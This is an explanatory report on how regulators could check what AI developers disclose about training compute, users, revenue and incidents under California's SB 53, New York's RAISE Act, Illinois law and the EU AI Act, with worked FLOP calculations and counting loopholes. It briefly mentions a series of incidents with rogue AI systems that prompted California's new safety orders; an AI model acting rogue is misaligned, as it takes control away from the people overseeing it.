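# Verifying what AI developers report about their own compute, deployment and incidents

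## What AI developers report and how a reported figure can be wrong

Verifying an AI developer's reports means checking what a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google says about itself against evidence. These statements are mainly about how much computation the company used to train a model, how many people use the model, and what has gone wrong with it. Any such statement is a disclosure, whether the company publishes it or files it with a regulator. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report on themselves, but regulators can directly observe little of what developers report. For example, a data centre looks the same from the road whatever its chips are computing.

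The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, under a stated rule for which operations count.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

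A regulator in Sacramento who wanted to test that statement would get little help from outside estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that the estimates of the research group Epoch AI can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models have no estimate. With that much error, the true figure behind an estimate of 10^26 could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

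Outside estimates also depend on assumptions that can be adjusted to fit a company's figure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that the first training of Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations. To fit a reported figure about four times lower, Nesov assumed a different number format, lower chip utilisation (the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves) and half as much training text per parameter. Because all three changes are plausible, the estimate cannot refute the company's figure. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

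A regulator could check the figure in ways that a forum commenter can't. It could demand the training logs and recalculate the figure, compare the result with a cloud provider's bills, require signed usage records from the chips, or send in an auditor. But the logs come from Anthropic, so recalculating the figure from them would mainly check the company's arithmetic.

### Who must report what

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).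 New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) used this threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models such rules will cover.

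| Law | Developers covered | Main reports and recipients | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | To the public: safety framework, transparency report for each new model. To the Office of Emergency Services: quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue lines | Similar public documents and quarterly summaries; incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
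| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue lines | Similar public documents and quarterly summaries; incidents to the emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; further duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | To the Commission: notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold (Article 52). To the AI Office on request: technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI). To the AI Office: serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

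The state laws require very few numbers. A Californian transparency report must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. Neither list includes training compute or the number of users.

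In these states, a developer decides whether it has to report by adding up its own computing operations and comparing the total with 10^26. If it undercounts and wrongly falls below that threshold, the regulator receives no report at all, rather than one with a false number. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and one factor it must consider is whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

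European law comes closer to requiring the figure itself. A provider's notice under Article 52 must include the information needed to show that its model has met the threshold, and Annex XI requires documentation of the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider keeps that documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, but need not publish it. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the numbers of registered business users and end users.

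Much of the reporting discussed as AI transparency is voluntary or only proposed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute among uses, how much of its research AI performs and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reported on those metrics in September 2026 in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Two months later, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every company log each workload with its chip-hours and purpose, publish the totals and submit the log for audit. California may add its own requirements. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the governor's order for new safety rules, which followed a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

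### Four ways to reach a wrong number

A developer that used a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model might count only 0.9 × 10^26 for several reasons.

A reported figure may be wrong because of an honest error. For example, an engineer might multiply chip-hours by the chip's speed for the wrong number format, or the logs from two weeks of restarted training might go missing. Anyone with the underlying records can redo the calculation and find the mistake, and the company has no reason to resist the check.

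A reported figure can also mislead through shading, which means choosing definitions, dates or omissions so that a literally true report gives a false impression. For example, a company might count the main training run, leave out the reinforcement learning that followed, and accurately describe the result as "pretraining compute". Recalculating the total will not expose this, because the arithmetic is correct. The remedy is for the regulator to fix the definition in advance. SB 53 has such a definition, which requires the total to include the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its December figure includes training after the first stage.

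Omission is harder to catch. The missing 0.3 × 10^26 might be a separate stage of training that the company never counted. In the extreme case, the company leaves out an entire model, whose training is then an undeclared run, meaning one that should have been reported and was not. A checker who works backwards from the report will not find it, so the search has to start from another source, such as a list of every job the company's chips ran that year.

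A reported figure may also be wrong because someone falsified the records. The edited logs add up to the false total, so a check that relies on the company's own files will confirm it.

The public allegations against AI developers so far look more like omission than forgery. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an accusation, not a finding, and even if it is right, everything OpenAI did publish could still be true.

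The clearest recent example of falsification comes from outside AI. Charlie Javice sold the student-finance start-up Frank to JPMorgan Chase in 2021 for $175 million, claiming it had about 4.25 million users. The real number was under 300,000. When the bank asked for evidence before the purchase, Javice provided a list of fake customers that she paid an academic to generate. A federal jury convicted her of fraud in March 2025.

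SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects reasonable honest mistakes. A compute figure or user count may not be covered unless it bears on catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

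### Incentives in both directions

A developer near a threshold has an incentive to report a low number. If a model was trained with 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, understating the figure by 5% is enough to take it out of the state laws. A company with no other model above the threshold benefits most, because it avoids the whole regime of framework, quarterly summaries and incident reports. A company that has already trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer whatever it reports about the next, so it avoids only the duties attached to that model. Companies near the $500 million revenue threshold have a similar incentive to understate their revenue.

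Anthropic's disclosure does not fit this pattern well. McCandlish also said that the company had been recommending since June that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that it expected the change to bring in more Claude models than rival models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A company trying to avoid a law does not usually ask lawmakers to widen it. But a low figure also makes the company's researchers look good and supports its argument that regulators should look beyond the size of training runs. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that the figure is biased in either direction.

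AI developers have a commercial incentive to overstate their user numbers, because investors pay for growth and a larger audience attracts customers and staff. Regulation can create an incentive to understate them. In the EU, for example, a high count can help trigger extra duties. A company might therefore prefer to give investors a higher number than it gives the European Commission. A checker can compare the figures given to each for the same month. They ought to agree once the definitions match, and if they don't, the company has to explain why.

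AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much would have some downside for Anthropic.

### The vocabulary of checking

A report is accurate if what it contains is correct, and complete if it leaves out nothing that it should include. A report can be accurate without being complete, and vice versa. If a company carried out six training runs but lists only five, with correct totals, its report is accurate but incomplete, and even a thorough check of those five will not reveal the sixth.

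No figure is exactly right, so a checker also needs a standard of materiality, meaning the size of error above which a report would mislead the people who rely on it. When a law sets a threshold, that size depends on how close the reported figure is to the threshold. If a developer reports 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the figure is 2% too low, the model is above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the error is material. Reporting 2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25 is a much larger error, but it changes nothing under American or European law. It might still mislead a researcher studying how fast training runs are growing.

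Corroboration means testing a report against evidence that the reporting firm did not produce or cannot easily alter, such as an electricity company's meter readings. Evidence that the firm did not produce can be weaker than evidence it cannot easily alter, because the source may not be independent. For example, the cloud provider that invoices a developer may also be a large investor in it.

Accountants and computer scientists use "attestation" to mean different things. Third-party attestation is a signed opinion by an independent person or firm on whether a report is accurate. Remote attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. An accountant's opinion rests on judgement and can cover a whole company, whereas a chip's signature involves no judgement and covers only that chip.

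### How much of what developers publish can be checked now

Researchers have measured this in two ways, by counting what companies disclose and by testing whether outsiders could confirm it.

The main count of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of academics has run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training compute was among the most opaque topics, along with training data, usage, and the models' effects on the economy.

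Scores fell partly because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its flagship model, along with figures for energy and carbon emissions; in 2025 it gave none of these, though it was still among the top three. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index awards points for publishing information, so a point is not evidence that a published figure is true.

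*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's audit for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether outsiders could confirm what companies publish. Chaudhury collected 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and scored each on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, using only the information released alongside the claim. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer had run the test.

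That percentage amounts to about 13 of the 61 claims, and even if the 61 were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true share between roughly 13% and 33%. Chaudhury devised the rubric for this audit and presents the audit as a proof of concept. A claim that can't be verified may still be true. Most of the claims are about how models behave, so the result applies to compute and user figures only by analogy, though ambiguous wording is surely as common there.

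A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar but less severe problem. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark on a three-point scale, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored lowest, with 26.3% well supported. The two studies' percentages do not contradict each other, because "well supported" is a looser test than "directly verifiable" and the studies examined different documents.

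In both studies, the checker has the same access as a member of the public. Someone with inside access sees more but may not be free to share it. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Relying on METR's word is better than relying on Anthropic's, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

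Official reports are even less open to outsiders. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, provided they keep the full version for five years, and it exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. Journalists and academics cannot check what is withheld, so the state has to. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, describe this as a bargain in which companies disclose information and government bodies verify it. They add that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers disclosures about training data, argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably cannot investigate misleading reports because they lack AI expertise. It advises legislators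 not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also set up the means to check them.

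## Defining compute, users and revenue so that a report can be checked

Even an expert regulator with full access to a company's records cannot check a number that has no fixed definition. An auditor tests a report against a definition. If the definition allows three answers, the auditor has to accept whichever one the company chose, which will usually be the one that suits the company.

### What counts towards training compute

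Training a large model takes several stages. In pretraining, which usually uses most of the compute, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Developers also run experiments that fail, generate training text with other models (synthetic data), and train some models only to teach others. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which of this work to include in the reported compute.

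California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" and counts later changes to the model as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives synthetic data generation as an example.

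Two later documents turn the recital into more detailed counting rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under this parameter-update rule, computation counts if it changed the parameters or if it produced training material that depended on the model's current state.

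The European Commission (2025) adopted a broader rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

The two documents differ most clearly on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate it, because anyone can reuse the text to train another model and because an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 suggests counting it. The Commission follows the recital. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer in California could argue that generating it is not part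 of the "training run".

A rule that counts only the compute used for parameter updates is easier to check than one that also counts synthetic data generation. Parameter updates appear in the logs of a particular run, so an auditor knows where to look, whereas a developer may have generated its synthetic text months earlier, on other chips and for several models at once. But the narrower rule lets a developer lower its total by moving work from training to data generation.

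Distillation can move more compute out of the total. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs, so the student benefits from computation that went into the teacher. The Commission exempts the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues do too, though they would count the compute used to run the teacher if its outputs were not reusable text. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that helped to teach it. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the teacher's compute, so the Commission evidently dropped that rule before the final version.

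New York's legislators tried another solution in a 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*.

Neither of the two European documents counts failed experiments that taught the engineers something but contributed nothing to the model. Casper and colleagues object that this would let a developer omit a substantial part of its development. There are also borderline cases. Suppose a training run goes wrong and the engineers return to a copy of the model saved two weeks earlier. The lost two weeks updated the model's parameters, but none of those updates survive in the released model. A developer could defend either counting those two weeks or leaving them out.

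In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to produce each practice move and about 10^11 to train on it, a ratio of 540 to 1. The practice moves count under the parameter-update rule because they depended on the program's state at that moment. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the attempts are part of it. A regulator would probably include them, but a developer near the threshold would have a reason to argue that they should be excluded.

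Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the parts. Erben and colleagues generally do the same, counting any shared base model once, but when a developer assembles a new model from several existing models, they would count only the largest. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under theirs. They concede that developers could use this exception to hide compute.

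Recital 111 counts only compute used before deployment, while California's total also includes compute the developer uses to modify the model after release. If a different company does the later fine-tuning, it becomes a provider with its own duties under EU rules only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The last choice is how to count operations in different number formats. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length typically doubles the operations per second. A developer could halve its reported total by converting 8-bit operations into "16-bit equivalents". Both European documents rule this out by counting every operation equally. California also refers to integer operations, which stops a developer from switching some of its training to whole-number arithmetic and leaving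 that part out.

### The same model on both sides of the threshold

Heron is a hypothetical model. Its developer trained a large teacher model, never released it, and used it to write private training text. The developer then pretrained Heron, applied reinforcement learning, merged in a second version specialized in programming, and fine-tuned the result again after release. The amounts below are in units of 10^25 operations, so the American threshold is 10.0.

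| Work | Amount | Parameter-update rule | Recital 111 | Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including attempts | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training of the merged version | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning after release | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic text | 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
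| Failed runs and experiments | 1.5 | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Training the teacher | 5.0 | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| **Total** | **18.0** | **9.5** | **10.8 or more** | **11.5** | **9.5 or more** |

Heron is below 10^26 operations under the parameter-update rule and above it under the Commission's. In California, whether it exceeds 10^26 depends on whether the synthetic text counts as part of the training run. A developer that gave only "pretraining compute" in a press release could truthfully report 6.0, a third of what the whole project used. An auditor with perfect records could sign off on any of these totals. Heron would be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 under any of these counting methods, so the choice of method would matter only under the American laws.

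Error tolerances widen the range further. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of total compute. A model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could then be reported as 0.97 × 10^26. They consider this acceptable because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. Their reasoning holds for most models, but not for one just above a threshold.

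### What counts as a user

User numbers depend just as much on how they are defined. Suppose a chatbot had 200 million active accounts in March. Of these, 30 million were people's second accounts and 10 million belonged to software agents, which leaves 160 million people. In the last week of the month, only 120 million accounts were active, belonging to 95 million people. The same model also had 90 million users through a phone maker's assistant, 40 million of whom had accounts with the developer too.

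The company could truthfully report 95 million weekly users, 200 million monthly accounts or 290 million monthly users "across all products". The last figure adds the phone maker's customers to the developer's accounts without removing the overlap. Counting each person once gives 210 million for the month. The company would also have to decide whether "active" users include people whose phones automatically summarize their messages, since they may not know that they are using the model.

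In the EU, how business users are counted can affect whether the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Suppose a developer sells directly to 6,000 businesses in the EU and also supplies a software company that has 9,000 business customers there. The developer has 6,001 business users if the software company counts as one user, but at least 15,000 if the company's customers count too.

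AI agents make user counts less informative. If one employee runs fifty agents overnight, a count of people shows one user and a count of sessions may show thousands. A regulator could learn little from either figure about how much work the agents did, so a report on deployment should also give the number of tasks or hours of operation.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In September 2026 news organizations widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October they reported that it was about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributed the difference to sales through partners such as cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner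 sales.

The $70 billion figure came from information OpenAI's investors received so that they could compare OpenAI with Anthropic using Anthropic's accounting method. Both companies' methods comply with American accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice of method depends on how each company views its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

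The lower figure came from documents for OpenAI's financial backers, which the Financial Times had seen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that investors took the figure as bad news.

The two totals alone don't show how much OpenAI's partners sold or what share they kept. If partner sales explain the whole gap, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year, which might have been 80% of $25 billion in sales or 40% of $50 billion. We can tell only that their average cut was at least 29%, because partner sales cannot have exceeded the full $70 billion. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing one more number, its partner sales before the partners took their share.

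"Annualized" revenue is a loose term too. Hürriyet Daily News reports that companies typically calculate it by multiplying a single month's sales by twelve. If a company's sales grew by 10% a month and reached $50 million in December, its annualized revenue would be $600 million, but it would have taken in only about $375 million during the year.

California's $500 million threshold for large developers applies to "annual gross revenue" in the preceding year, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. That wording rules out annualized figures but does not clearly settle how to count partner sales. For example, a developer might have $360 million in direct sales and $200 million in sales through a cloud provider that keeps 35%. Customers paid $560 million for its products, but its accounts may show revenue of $490 million before expenses, and the company could call either figure gross. The question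 matters only for smaller companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are far above $500 million.

### Writing a definition that an auditor can use

Legislators can remove much of this ambiguity by making everything count unless a rule exempts it. The developer then has to justify each exclusion, and a technique invented after the law passed counts automatically. Casper and colleagues take this furthest. They would count all the computation a developer used on the way to the final system, with exemptions for openly available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society.

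Erben and colleagues advise against the exemption for safety work because safety training often makes a model more capable as well. The European Commission's version exempts purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This is easier to audit because an auditor can check whether the work changed the model instead of asking why the developer did it.

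A reconciliation table would show what a developer excluded. Heron's developer would start with all 18.0 × 10^25 operations, subtract 5.0 for the teacher, 2.0 for the synthetic text and 1.5 for failed runs, and arrive at 9.5. A reader who disagreed with one subtraction could add it back. American securities rules similarly require a listed company that publishes its own measure of profit to show how it differs from the standard one. Casper and colleagues propose that developers describe each activity, show the calculation and explain any estimate or exemption.

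Developers also need to state their method precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers estimate a model's compute in two ways and average the results, but their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. If the two estimates were 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean 0.992 × 10^26, so the choice of average would decide whether American law covered the model.

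A company may have good reasons to change its method, but the change can look like progress. If Heron's developer stopped counting the attempts in reinforcement learning, the total for its next model would fall, and readers might conclude that the company had become more efficient. To prevent this, the rules could require developers to recalculate their past figures by the new method and publish both sets. The rules could also require notice of a change before the reporting period begins, because a company that chooses its method after seeing the results can pick one that keeps it below a threshold.

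A developer could satisfy all these rules and still defeat their purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, Heron's total is 11.5 × 10^25. If its developer published the synthetic text online before training on it, the exemption for public data would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10^25, although the computation and the model would be the same. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators should still count resources that the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. They also suggest treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners could not split a model between them to stay below a threshold.

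A general anti-avoidance clause could go further and count any work that a developer kept separate mainly to avoid a threshold. Regulators would have to prove the developer's purpose, which is difficult, so the clause would work better as a backstop to specific rules than as a replacement for them.

The same approach works for users and revenue. A law could define a monthly user as a person who made at least one request in a calendar month, and require separate lines for direct customers, people who use the model through other companies' products, and agents. For revenue, it could require twelve months of actual sales, with partner sales shown before and after deducting the partners' share.

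### Whether detailed rules go out of date

Detailed rules can become outdated as training methods change, and developers can learn from a precise rule exactly what to avoid. Erben and colleagues wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it, while DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute budget after pretraining. They also expect every definition to encourage designs that comply with its wording but not its purpose. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release more error-prone models as a result.

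Thresholds written into law can also outlast the conditions they were meant for. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that the EU's compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

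Guidance is easier to change than a statute. While drafting its guidelines, the European Commission raised its threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Legislators could therefore put the general principle in the law and leave the list of techniques to guidance with a fixed review date. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when necessary but has not set a date. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year.

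Vague rules are even easier to avoid than detailed ones, because a developer can lower its total just by reinterpreting a word. To avoid a detailed rule, it has to change how it trains the model, which costs money, may make the model worse and leaves records for an auditor to find. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that FLOP counts measure danger well, but they still want clear criteria because they think a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty.

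Itemized reports would also make outdated definitions easier to replace. If developers filed the compute for each kind of work along with the total, a regulator that changed the definition in 2028 could recalculate the 2027 figures itself. It could not do this for a technique missing from the form, so the form needs a line for all other computation.

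## Testing a training-compute figure from the developer's documents

Once a law defines which work counts, a regulator can recalculate a developer's total from the developer's documents, without visiting a data centre. The regulator can start from the chips or from the model. The two calculations use different records, so comparing the results often reveals a mistake in one set.

### The two formulas

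The hardware formula starts from what the chips could have done at full speed:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation**

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists a peak for its H100 chip of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16, and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues estimate that language-model training reaches between 20% and 60% of peak speed.

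The parameter formula starts from the model:

**training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token and predict the next, the chip performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, or 2 operations per parameter. In training, it then works backwards through the model and calculates how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, or 4 per parameter, for a total of 6. Generating text, such as a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, takes 2 operations per parameter for each token because generation has no backward pass.

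"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Someone who put all 400 billion parameters into the formula would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

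### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers publish enough to fill in both formulas. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which is now an old model, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation that includes it gives 4.06 × 10^25. They consider the difference small enough to use the simple formula in most cases.

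For the hardware formula, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, so this is equivalent to about 78 days on all of them. One H100-hour at peak speed in BF16 is 3.56 × 10^18 operations, and Meta reports 41% utilisation for the main configuration:

(30.84 × 10^6) × (3.56 × 10^18) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

| Method | Result (FLOP) | Compared with the simple parameter formula |
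|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | – |
| Detailed count, including attention | 4.06 × 10^25 | 7% higher |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 | 19% higher |

The estimates differ by up to 19%, even though nobody suspects Meta of hiding anything here. The model's attention computation explains part of the gap. The rest implies that Meta booked about 11% more chip-hours than the training would have needed at the reported speed. Restarts, or fine-tuning after the main run, may have used some of that time. Chip failures probably account for little of it, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

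The example also shows how easily an outsider can overestimate compute. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, but the run used only part of it. An analyst who knew the cluster's size and the run's length, but assumed the run used every chip, would have come out almost 50% too high.

### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates. In earlier research they cite, the two methods usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance.

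An alarm that triggers only when a developer's two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten is very loose. The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so one estimate could equal the European threshold and the other the American one without triggering it. The factor of 2 is also generous for a regulator that has the real inputs. If Meta's figures can agree to within 19%, a regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation when the gap reaches 25% or 30%, and allege non-compliance only when it is much larger.

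The two estimates are not fully independent, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Under NVIDIA's instructions, utilisation is the number of operations the model should need for one training step, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the time that step took. The first number is calculated from the model's design, as in the parameter formula. When a regulator puts this utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving the operations per step multiplied by the number of steps that would fit into the reported time. The comparison still tests whether the reported time matches the number of steps, but if the developer has misstated the model's size, both estimates will contain the same error.

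One way around this is to ignore the reported utilisation and calculate the minimum chip time a training run would need. Reaching 10^26 operations in BF16 takes at least 28 million H100-hours, even if every chip runs at its peak speed throughout. A developer that can prove it trained in BF16 and used only 20 million has shown that it stayed below the American threshold, whatever the model's design. For training in FP8 the minimum is half that, so the regulator also has to know the number format.

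A single utilisation figure can also mislead when a run has several stages. Suppose a developer spends 50 million H100-hours on pretraining at 40% utilisation and another 20 million on reinforcement learning at 10%. The total is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but applying 40% to all 70 million hours gives about 10^26. Overstating the total this way would hurt the developer, but a developer that applied the 10% figure to too many hours would understate its compute and benefit.

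### A filing just under the threshold

Kestrel is an invented model with 400 billion active parameters. Its developer tells the regulator that it trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, using 28,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation in BF16. Both formulas give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% below the American threshold.

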